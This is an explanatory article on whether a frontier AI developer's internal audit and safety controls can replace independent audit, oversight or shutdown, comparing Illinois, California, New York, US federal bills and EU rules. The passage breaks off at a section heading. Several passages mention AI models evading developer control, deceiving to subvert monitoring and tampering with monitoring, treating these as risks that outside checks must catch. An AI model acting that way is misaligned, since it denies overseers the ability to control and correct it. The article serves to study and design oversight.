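# Replacing Independent Audit, Oversight or Shutdown of AI with a Developer's Internal Controls

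## Independent channels, internal controls and what replacing one means

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence test their models before release, monitor how customers use them and review their own safety decisions. Some laws and proposals add outside checks, such as an independent audit of the company, an official's approval before a release, or a person not employed by the company who has the power to have a system stopped. Whether a developer may meet such a requirement with its own safeguards is a new question for AI, but aviation regulators have dealt with a version of it for decades.

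On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring yearly audits by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audits from 2028 for large frontier developers, which are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the act's rules on its safety framework, the published document in which a developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk.

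Suppose such a company offers its internal audit team instead. The offer is serious: the team is well staffed, reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks, and may open any log. The Illinois act would not allow the substitution, because a company's own employees are not a third party, but other rules are looser.

That team is an internal control: a safeguard, monitor or review that the developer designs, runs and can change. The outside auditor is an independent channel, a way of checking or stopping a system that the developer does not control and that should still work when the developer's own controls fail. The company is offering the team in the auditor's place as a compensating control, a term with a settled definition in computer security. *Compensating controls*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines them as controls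 that an organisation employs "in lieu of" those on a standard list and that give "equivalent or comparable protection". Equivalence is a finding, under a stated legal or technical test, that the substitute protects as well as the requirement it replaces. Establishing it is harder than swapping one control for another, because it takes evidence and somebody to judge that evidence, and the developer is poorly placed to judge its own offer.

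An internal audit team has real advantages. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces internal audit to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Internal auditors learn how a safety process runs in practice, stay long enough to see whether a fix held, and can examine secret material without sending it outside the company's own security. Gomez and colleagues concede that outsiders may see the result as "marking one's own homework", and they present internal audit as a complement to outside evaluation. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues consider an internal audit function, on its own, too dependent on the company to give credible assurance. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research,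 and so have an interest in the answer, but the advocates of internal audit do not contradict them on this point.

An insider and an outsider may also be answering different questions. A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a developer did what its own safety framework or the law requires. An adequacy assessment is an outside judgement of whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework says. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. That makes it mostly a compliance audit, though the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could do well in it. An internal team with a broad mandate might ask harder questions than an outsider with a narrow one, so a comparison of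 the two has to consider what each may examine as well as who employs it.

### Finding, deciding and stopping

Outside checks do three jobs. Audit and assessment find problems. Oversight determines whether to release, restrict or hold back a model given those problems. Shutdown stops a system that is already running.

Under the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor's role is limited to reporting whether the company has substantially complied, explaining any material deviations and recommending improvements. The company publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and still decides whether to release its next model.

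A company can find a problem and still not fix it. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a US credit-reporting company that had a data breach in 2017. Equifax kept risk registers and had written policies for handling incidents, but investigators found that it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

The jobs also have different timescales, so a substitute that suits one may be useless for another. An audit can take weeks, and next year's audit can catch what this year's missed, but a shutdown has to work when it is needed. A first-rate internal audit team could test whether the company's staff can contain a misbehaving model, which Gomez and colleagues count among the proper subjects of internal audit, but that gives nobody outside the company a way to stop one. The Illinois act's definition of catastrophic risk includes mass harm from a model "evading the control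 of its frontier developer or user", in which case the developer's own off switch might not work.

### Kinds of independence

The word "independent" covers several properties, and a checker can have some without the others. A committee of the US National Academies distinguished three of them when it studied the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, managerial independence, more often called organisational independence, means that the checkers answer to an organisation other than the one building the system, and choose for themselves what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that somebody outside the project controls their budget, so nobody on the project can cut their funding. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in building the system, form their own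 understanding of the problem and use their own tools. NASA still lists technical, managerial and cost layers of independence in its software guidance. For AI, informational independence, the ability to learn the facts without relying on the developer's account, also matters a great deal.

The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was organisationally independent of the Shuttle programme, because it reported to the centre's director, but it was not financially independent, because part of its money came from the programme. The US Navy achieved all three of the committee's kinds of independence for its Trident submarines without going outside the Navy, by having one naval laboratory write the software and a separate one check it. Independence evidently does not require two companies, although a naval laboratory is not under pressure to bring a product to market before its rivals. The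 National Academies committee saw weaker protection within a single commercial firm. A checking team with its own line of management keeps some technical and organisational independence, but it feels "the pressures of corporate profit and expediency", and because it shares the developers' culture it is prone to overlook the same problems.

The Illinois auditor is also only partly independent. It is a separate organisation, neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie payment to the audit's results. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor hired this way may suspect that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings, and that letting companies pick their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Other professions treat an auditor's independence as at risk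 once a single client provides a certain share of the firm's yearly fees, typically 10% or 15%. A firm that specialises in auditing frontier developers could find it hard to stay below that level because there are so few of them.

The act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. How much an outsider can learn this way varies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed a report by the AI developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance according to how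 much the auditor has to take on trust. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the top level, and in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

An internal audit team has access to a lot of information, but it has no financial independence and only as much organisational independence as the board is willing to defend. Even when a company outsources internal audit entirely, as some do, it is still an internal control if the company sets the team's mandate and can rewrite it.

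The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that independent checkers found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but that the further a checking team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers.

### Redundancy and shared faults

Engineers install a second safeguard so that something still works when the first one fails. This is called redundancy, and it helps only to the extent that the two safeguards do not fail together. Two smoke alarms on the same mains circuit both stop working in a power cut. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables two or more safeguards at once. A third alarm on the same circuit would fail too, but a cheap battery alarm would keep working. The battery alarm adds diversity, which means building safeguards in different ways, or having different people build them, so that they do not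 share faults. Engineers can estimate how much protection a shared fault takes away.

An AI developer's safeguards can share a point of failure in less visible ways. Suppose an automatic monitor and the internal audit team both read the same activity log, and the log omits some of what the model does. Both will miss the omitted activity, and so will an outside auditor who works from that log, however separate the auditor's firm and finances are. The National Academies committee foresaw this problem with software tools. Where checkers had to borrow the developers' simulators or test equipment, it wanted them to test those tools too, in case the tools hid the errors they were looking for. NASA's experience supports this concern. Serious issues in the Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, despite the work of the agency's best engineers, and new methods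 and fresh perspectives kept revealing more.

Commercial pressure can also be a common cause of failure. A release deadline that leads a company to shorten its testing may also lead it to narrow what its reviewers examine, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their reviews or sign off early. Using different tools does not protect a channel from this pressure, just as a separate budget does not help when two channels rely on the same log. A channel therefore needs the kind of independence that matches the failure it is meant to catch. The AI model itself could be another common cause. Under the Illinois act, a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring is a reportable incident if it materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A model able to do that might defeat several internal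 controls at once.

Outside auditors can share faults with one another. If the whole industry relied on two or three firms with the same methods, a blind spot in those methods would affect every audit, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors.

### Four ways a requirement gives way

People speak loosely of internal controls "replacing" an outside check when quite different things have happened.

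The strictest form of replacement is a formal finding of equivalence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes one when an aircraft design cannot meet a rule's literal requirements but has compensating features that are shown to make it as safe. The paperwork lists the rule, the design, any changes or limits the agency imposed, and the reasons the result is as safe as the rule intended. The rules must allow this option before anyone can use it. The FAA's *Equivalent Safety Provisions for Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluations (SFAR 88)* (2002) added it to fuel-tank requirements that had lacked it.

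An applicant for an exemption asks the authority to lift a requirement in its case, rather than claiming to have met it by other means. According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, the agency may grant an exemption if it is in the public interest and provides an equivalent level of safety, so in aviation both routes require that level of safety. Another statute could allow exemptions without this condition.

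Exemptions are not rare. *An Evaluation of Equivalent Levels of Safety Findings and Exemptions* (2012), produced for the FAA by the consultancy R.G.W. Cherry & Associates, covers cabin-safety cases in the agency's records up to 2006 for aircraft with up to 60 seats. It lists 14 findings of equivalence and 84 exemption requests, of which the agency granted 38 in full and 36 in part. The most common subject was the sideways-facing sofa in business jets. The injury limits in the seat-testing rule suited passengers who face forwards or backwards, and the rule's drafters had not considered sofas. Applicants still had to justify each request.

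In other cases a rule allows internal controls from the start. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that many frontier developers have signed, calls on signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their management of systemic risk is adequate, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. Gomez and colleagues read the code as letting the company decide who does this work. A signatory that uses its own auditors has therefore not replaced an independent check, because the code did not require an outsider for this work.

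Finally, legislators may weaken a requirement before it becomes law. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, would have made large developers hire third-party auditors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that neither the final version nor California's law includes this requirement, although California's policy working group had recommended third-party audits. Illinois legislators also amended their bill, after concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others, but they kept the audit requirement. The Daily Herald reported that the changes clarified who may audit, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Legislators can drop a duty in negotiation without finding that the remaining rules protect as well. A New York developer that relies on internal audit is therefore obeying the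 law, but it cannot cite that law as a judgement that internal audit is equal to an outside one.

People hold three positions on when a developer's internal controls should replace an independent channel. The first is that they never should. The second is that they may once someone has shown that they give equal protection. The third is that developers should rely mostly on internal controls regardless. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether internal and independent checks fail together, whether an independent checker reports different things from an internal one, whether anybody can show equal protection for an AI system, and who should control the means of shutting one down.

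## What AI law says about replacing an outside auditor or assessor

Whether a developer may rely on its own controls depends on where it does business and what it builds. Illinois requires an outside audit and accepts no internal substitute, while California and New York don't require an outside audit. The EU lets the providers of most high-risk AI systems check their own compliance. Several proposals in the US Congress would introduce private or government checkers, but none is law as of December 2026. None of these regimes has a procedure like the FAA's for judging an individual applicant's alternative to a requirement. The closest is a clause in the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which sets a looser test than equivalence.

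### Illinois

The central duty under the Illinois act known as SB 315 is to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The act does not define a third party, but its ban on financial interests between developer and auditor rules out a subsidiary, even though a subsidiary, unlike an internal team, is a separate legal person.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Audits must follow generally accepted standards and best practices. No agency licenses the auditors, so in practice the developer decides who is qualified and the state can object only afterwards. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million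 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois act doesn't limit how far an auditor may rely on the findings of a company's internal audit team, so that team could still do much of the work behind an audit. Financial auditors also use the work of internal auditors, under professional rules about when they may trust it. An Illinois auditor who mostly reread the internal team's files would have to disclose this, because the report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information used. But the state might not learn much from the disclosure, because the company sends the state a redacted copy of the report.

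The act accepts one kind of substitute, under Section 17, which requires the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that a developer may follow in place of the Illinois rules. A federal text qualifies only if its incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those of Illinois and it aims to deal with catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. It must also require "the large frontier developer to undergo independent third-party audits" on terms at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses this option declares it to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as complying to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard violates the Illinois act.

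A developer can therefore replace a state audit with a federal one, but it cannot replace either with its own controls, even a well-staffed internal audit team. The agency compares one legal text with another and never examines a company's safeguards.

The two audits can differ in scope. The Illinois audit covers everything in section 10 of the act: the safety framework, the transparency reports that accompany new models, and the summaries of risk from internal use that developers send to the agency. A federal audit would have to cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting. The Illinois audit does not directly cover incident reporting, because that is in a different section of the act. The agency will have some discretion over what counts as substantially equivalent.

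For now there is no federal audit statute to designate. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly had a much looser clause. It would have treated a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol as meeting one of the bill's main duties if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements for general-purpose models, or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Those EU requirements are set out in a code of practice that sometimes lets a developer go without outside evaluators, so the clause could have allowed developers to replace external checks with internal ones under Illinois law.

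### How California and New York came to have no audit

The Illinois audit clause comes from a Californian bill, SB 1047, that never became law. The bill, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026. The auditor's report had to include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls and of the senior staff responsible for them, and Illinois legislators later used nearly the same words. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them, so the veto is little evidence for or against audits.

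A July 2025 draft of SB 53, the successor to that bill, would also have required yearly independent audits, but only from 2030. Legislators removed the clause before passing the bill that September, and the law Newsom signed relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When it releases a new model, it must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

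These provisions require developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators, but not to use any. A developer that used none for a model could apparently comply by saying so, unless its framework promised outside evaluation. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, but a developer writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Illinois law contains the same two disclosure provisions in addition to its audit requirement.

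New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement before legislators passed it in June 2025. The version they passed still required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and it barred the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with legislators. The amendments replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's and set up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one regulatory template.

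*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. Some developers once proposed more than that. OpenAI, according to the paper, advocated licensing powerful models. Illinois has since gone further than the consensus, with little opposition at the end. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

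### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal for outside checks began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited twice a year by licensed private verifiers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft and then split it into separate bills. Obernolte introduced the one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors.

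The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two checks instead of a single audit. One is a compliance audit for large frontier developers, meaning those that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Each would have to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the frontier AI framework of such developer". The rules on the auditor's competence, payment and financial interests are almost the same as in Illinois, but the auditor would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. The auditor would check the company only against its own framework, whereas an Illinois auditor also checks the framework and the company's reports against the statute. The bill partly makes up for this by having a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary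 for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks.

Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, would also need an adequacy assessment. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess the adequacy of its framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation of risks. The standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This leaves a great deal to the verifier's judgement, because two competent verifiers could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether its benefits are worth the danger.

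The bill gives the verifier some protection against its client. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over the wording before officials saw it. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

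To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods that the Under Secretary finds adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the plan proved materially misleading, if the verifier departed seriously from the plan, neglected its legal duties or lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

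The most important ground for revoking a verifier's licence is that it approved models whose risks were not acceptably controlled. The verifier could then keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This gives verifiers a reason to report bad news to the companies that pay them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the licensed-verifier model and lobbies for it, praises the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves inadequate. The threat of losing the licence would have to be the main incentive for careful work, because the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct.

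A developer could not substitute internal controls for either the compliance audit or the adequacy assessment. The bill has no clause accepting such controls as equivalent, and a developer's own subsidiary could hardly show independence from the AI industry. The adequacy assessment might never happen, however, because the duty begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with the capacity to do the work. If no organisation qualified, very large developers would undergo only the compliance audit.

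The July text would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including audit or assessment "by a person other than its developer". That would probably have ended the Illinois audit. Charlie Bullock made a similar objection to the June draft in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), calling it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it would override so much state law.

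Trahan has since revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Hashim and colleagues confirm that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place and say it sets no binding federal safety standards. If the bill became law, the Illinois agency would have to decide whether the federal audit was equivalent to its own.

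Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, which will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January. The audit provisions may outlast the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference in September that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

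### Other federal proposals

According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get a licence for an advanced AI model before releasing it. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the licensing regime, and independent verification organisations would check the models. A developer's internal tests might support its application, but the developer could not approve its own release.

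The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Officials would do the testing, so there would be no need to license private assessors and no risk that developers' fees would compromise them. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and until then oversight would still depend mostly on developers' own controls.

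Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would regularly review each covered developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a listed kind to the Commerce Department. The evaluators would register with the department. Registration can be much less demanding than the FRONTIER Act's licence, which depends on the quality of the verifier's methods. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

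The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for checking AI models. Its sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model before release, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An overstretched agency could therefore leave the public relying on the developer's own tests, even though no one had judged those tests adequate.

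### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment before selling it in the EU, to show that the system meets the law's requirements. The act offers two main versions of this assessment. Under Annex VI, called internal control, the provider does the assessment itself. Annex VII involves a notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by an EU state to carry out such assessments.

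Article 43 determines which procedure applies. Annex III of the act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, providers must follow the internal procedure, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". The provider of a system that ranks job applicants therefore needs no outside assessor, and is not replacing one, because the legislators never required one for that use. The European Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to these areas.

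Under Annex VI, the provider checks that its own quality management system complies with the act. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets requirements such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. It then checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. National authorities can investigate once the system is on the market, but no outsider has to review it before then.

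The eighth area is biometrics, which includes some kinds of facial recognition. Here, a provider may use either procedure if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The provider must go to a notified body if it applied only part of a standard, or if no such standards exist and the Commission has not issued specifications to fill the gap.

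In biometrics, providers may assess themselves only if they follow detailed rules written by outsiders. These rules partly compensate for the missing assessor, although nobody has to find that they protect people as well as an assessor would. An honest provider can follow a standard on what to test and still misread the results, with no outside assessor to catch the mistake.

Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it may ask for more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own adequate tests where appropriate. It can also get access to the model, including its parameters, once it has exhausted other reasonable ways to verify compliance. After issuing a certificate, it audits the provider periodically. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body,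 as an Illinois developer chooses and pays its auditor, but a national authority has first assessed the body's competence and independence.

Two other provisions let a provider avoid or postpone an outside assessment without showing that its own controls are equivalent. Under Article 6, a provider may decide and document for itself that a system in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. Article 46 lets a national authority temporarily permit the sale of a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The assessment must still be completed.

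In 2026 the EU amended the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, whose main effect on conformity assessment was to delay it. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The package kept the basic division between internal control and notified bodies.

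AI in a regulated product generally goes through the assessment procedure set by that product's law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Article 43 of the AI Act allows this only if the standards the manufacturer applied also cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to involve a notified body in assessing safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions. An example might be a learning system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close. The requirement applies even if the manufacturer has followed every harmonised standard. For some other dangerous machines, such as certain circular saws, following the standards is enough to keep the assessment in-house.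 The EU's legislators evidently thought that manufacturers would find it harder to vouch for a safeguard that learns. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers a component that learned only during development and stays fixed once sold.

### General-purpose models in the EU

A different part of the AI Act covers most of the models that worry American legislators. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the act presumes to include models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The models do not go through conformity assessment, and Article 55 does not specify who must evaluate them. One of the act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, refers to "internal or independent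 external testing", as appropriate.

Until harmonised standards exist, a provider can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". This is closer to a compensating-control rule than anything in American AI law is, because a company offers its own measures and a public authority judges them. In 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a company could compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. The resulting document would somewhat resemble the paperwork behind an FAA finding of equivalence.

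The legal test is weaker, though, because the provider has to show only that its means are adequate for meeting the act's obligations, not that they protect as well as the code would. Since the act never requires an outside evaluator, a provider could argue that thorough internal evaluation meets Article 55, and the Commission would have to decide whether it does. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model directly when the provider's information is insufficient, and may appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026.

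Developers that sign the Code of Practice take on more than the act requires. The code's safety chapter commits them to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own testing, and to give outside evaluators free access for research after release.

The commitment to outside testing before release has two exceptions. A signatory may skip the testing for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the code's risk assessment. The signatory makes that comparison itself, subject to the code's criteria and the AI Office's scrutiny, so its own judgement can determine whether an outside evaluation takes place. A signatory may also skip the testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must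 then account for the extra uncertainty from the missing evaluation when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The code's second exception covers a developer that cannot find a competent auditor, and lets the release go ahead with a larger margin for doubt. Among the American texts, Illinois makes no allowance for this situation, while the FRONTIER Act would postpone the adequacy assessment until a licensed verifier had capacity. The code's approach best reflects what the developer has lost by going without an auditor, but the developer decides how large the margin should be.

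### The regimes compared

The table gives each regime's status in December 2026. For bills and drafts, the last column describes what would happen if they became law.

| Regime | Status | Who checks | May internal controls take the outsider's place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Third-party auditor, without a licence | No. A designated federal regime may stand in, but only one that "requires" independent third-party audits |
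| California SB 53 | Law | The developer, which discloses its use of outsiders | There is no outside audit to replace |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law; applies from January 2027 | The developer, with a state office overseeing disclosure | There is no outside audit to replace |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill, since revised | Third-party auditor | No: "independent audit of compliance" |
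| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill, since revised | Verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, as well as the auditor | No, but the duty waits until a licensed verifier has capacity |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verifiers, with government approval of each model | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | No, but most measures take 18 months to start |
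| Anthropic's proposal | Private draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | No |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | NSA | No, but release may go ahead if the government misses its deadline |
| EU AI Act, seven of the eight listed areas | Law; applies from December 2027 | The provider, under Annex VI | Internal control is the required procedure |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | Law; applies from December 2027 | The provider or a notified body | Yes, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications |
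| EU Machinery Regulation, self-evolving safety components | Law; applies from January 2027 | Notified body | No, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Law, in force | The provider, with the AI Office able to evaluate | Possibly, as "alternative adequate means of compliance", if the Commission accepts them |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Independent external evaluators, as well as the developer | Only for a similarly safe or safer model, or after a failed search for evaluators |

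## The view that an independent channel cannot be replaced

Illinois accepts only another outside audit as a substitute for the one it requires. Supporters of the strict view think every law on advanced AI should work this way, for three main reasons. A company's internal checks share the blind spots of the people and systems they check. The company that employs the checkers gains from a favourable answer. And people outside the company cannot rely on assurances they cannot verify. Each argument could succeed or fail without the others, and they do not all call for the same kind of outsider.

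Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for outside checks on AI developers, though they stop short of saying that nothing can replace those checks. They present auditing as an addition to internal safety work, recommend that governments begin by requiring audits of the AI they buy, and leave open what form a wider legal duty should take. But they are sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", and anyone who accepts their reasons will hesitate to let a developer's own controls replace an auditor.

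### What the outside auditor would do

The paper defines frontier AI auditing as an outsider rigorously checking whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and judging the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish. This definition combines a compliance audit with an adequacy assessment, but the assessment has little to measure against so far because, as the paper admits, nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

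The auditor would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might clear a public chatbot while the company's own staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The company might connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the test. Or its public service might be secure while its model weights are poorly protected, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

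At a minimum, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to query the system freely. For more confidence, auditors would need the model's weights and internal activity, versions with the safeguards removed, records of decisions and incidents, and interviews with staff. They would also need an account of how the company used its computing power, which could reveal an undisclosed training run. To protect secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors. In return, the company would not watch the tests or train its models on the test questions. If the company refused access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors may.

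A deeper audit can establish more, and the paper describes what an auditor could still miss at each of its four assurance levels.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
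| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, safety records and staff across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
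| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The depth of the audit can vary with the risk, but every level requires a third party.

This is a weakness of the strict view as a policy for today. At level 1 the auditor mostly trusts the company's statements, and the paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits of this kind. A law that required an outside auditor but accepted level 1 would rule out a strong internal team in favour of an outsider who mostly had to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues think that even a level 1 audit adds meaningful evidence to a self-assessment. That is a good reason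 to have both, but it does not show that the audit would be better than the internal team.

### Shared blind spots

People who work together come to share assumptions about what could go wrong. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and help one another explain away warnings. They add that developers can't fully foresee the risks their systems create for people outside the company. An outsider brings different expertise, and an auditor with several clients may recognise a weakness it has already seen at another company.

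There is some direct evidence that outsiders help. Government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But nobody tested whether a fresh team inside the company would have found the same problems, so it is unclear whether the testers' independence mattered.

In reliability engineering, Marvin Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* distinguishes the root cause of a failure, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. Rausand writes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, and his list for industrial equipment includes the same design, software, procedures, staff and location. Two review teams at an AI developer could easily share most of these, and some of their members might have built the systems they now review.

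### How much a second check adds

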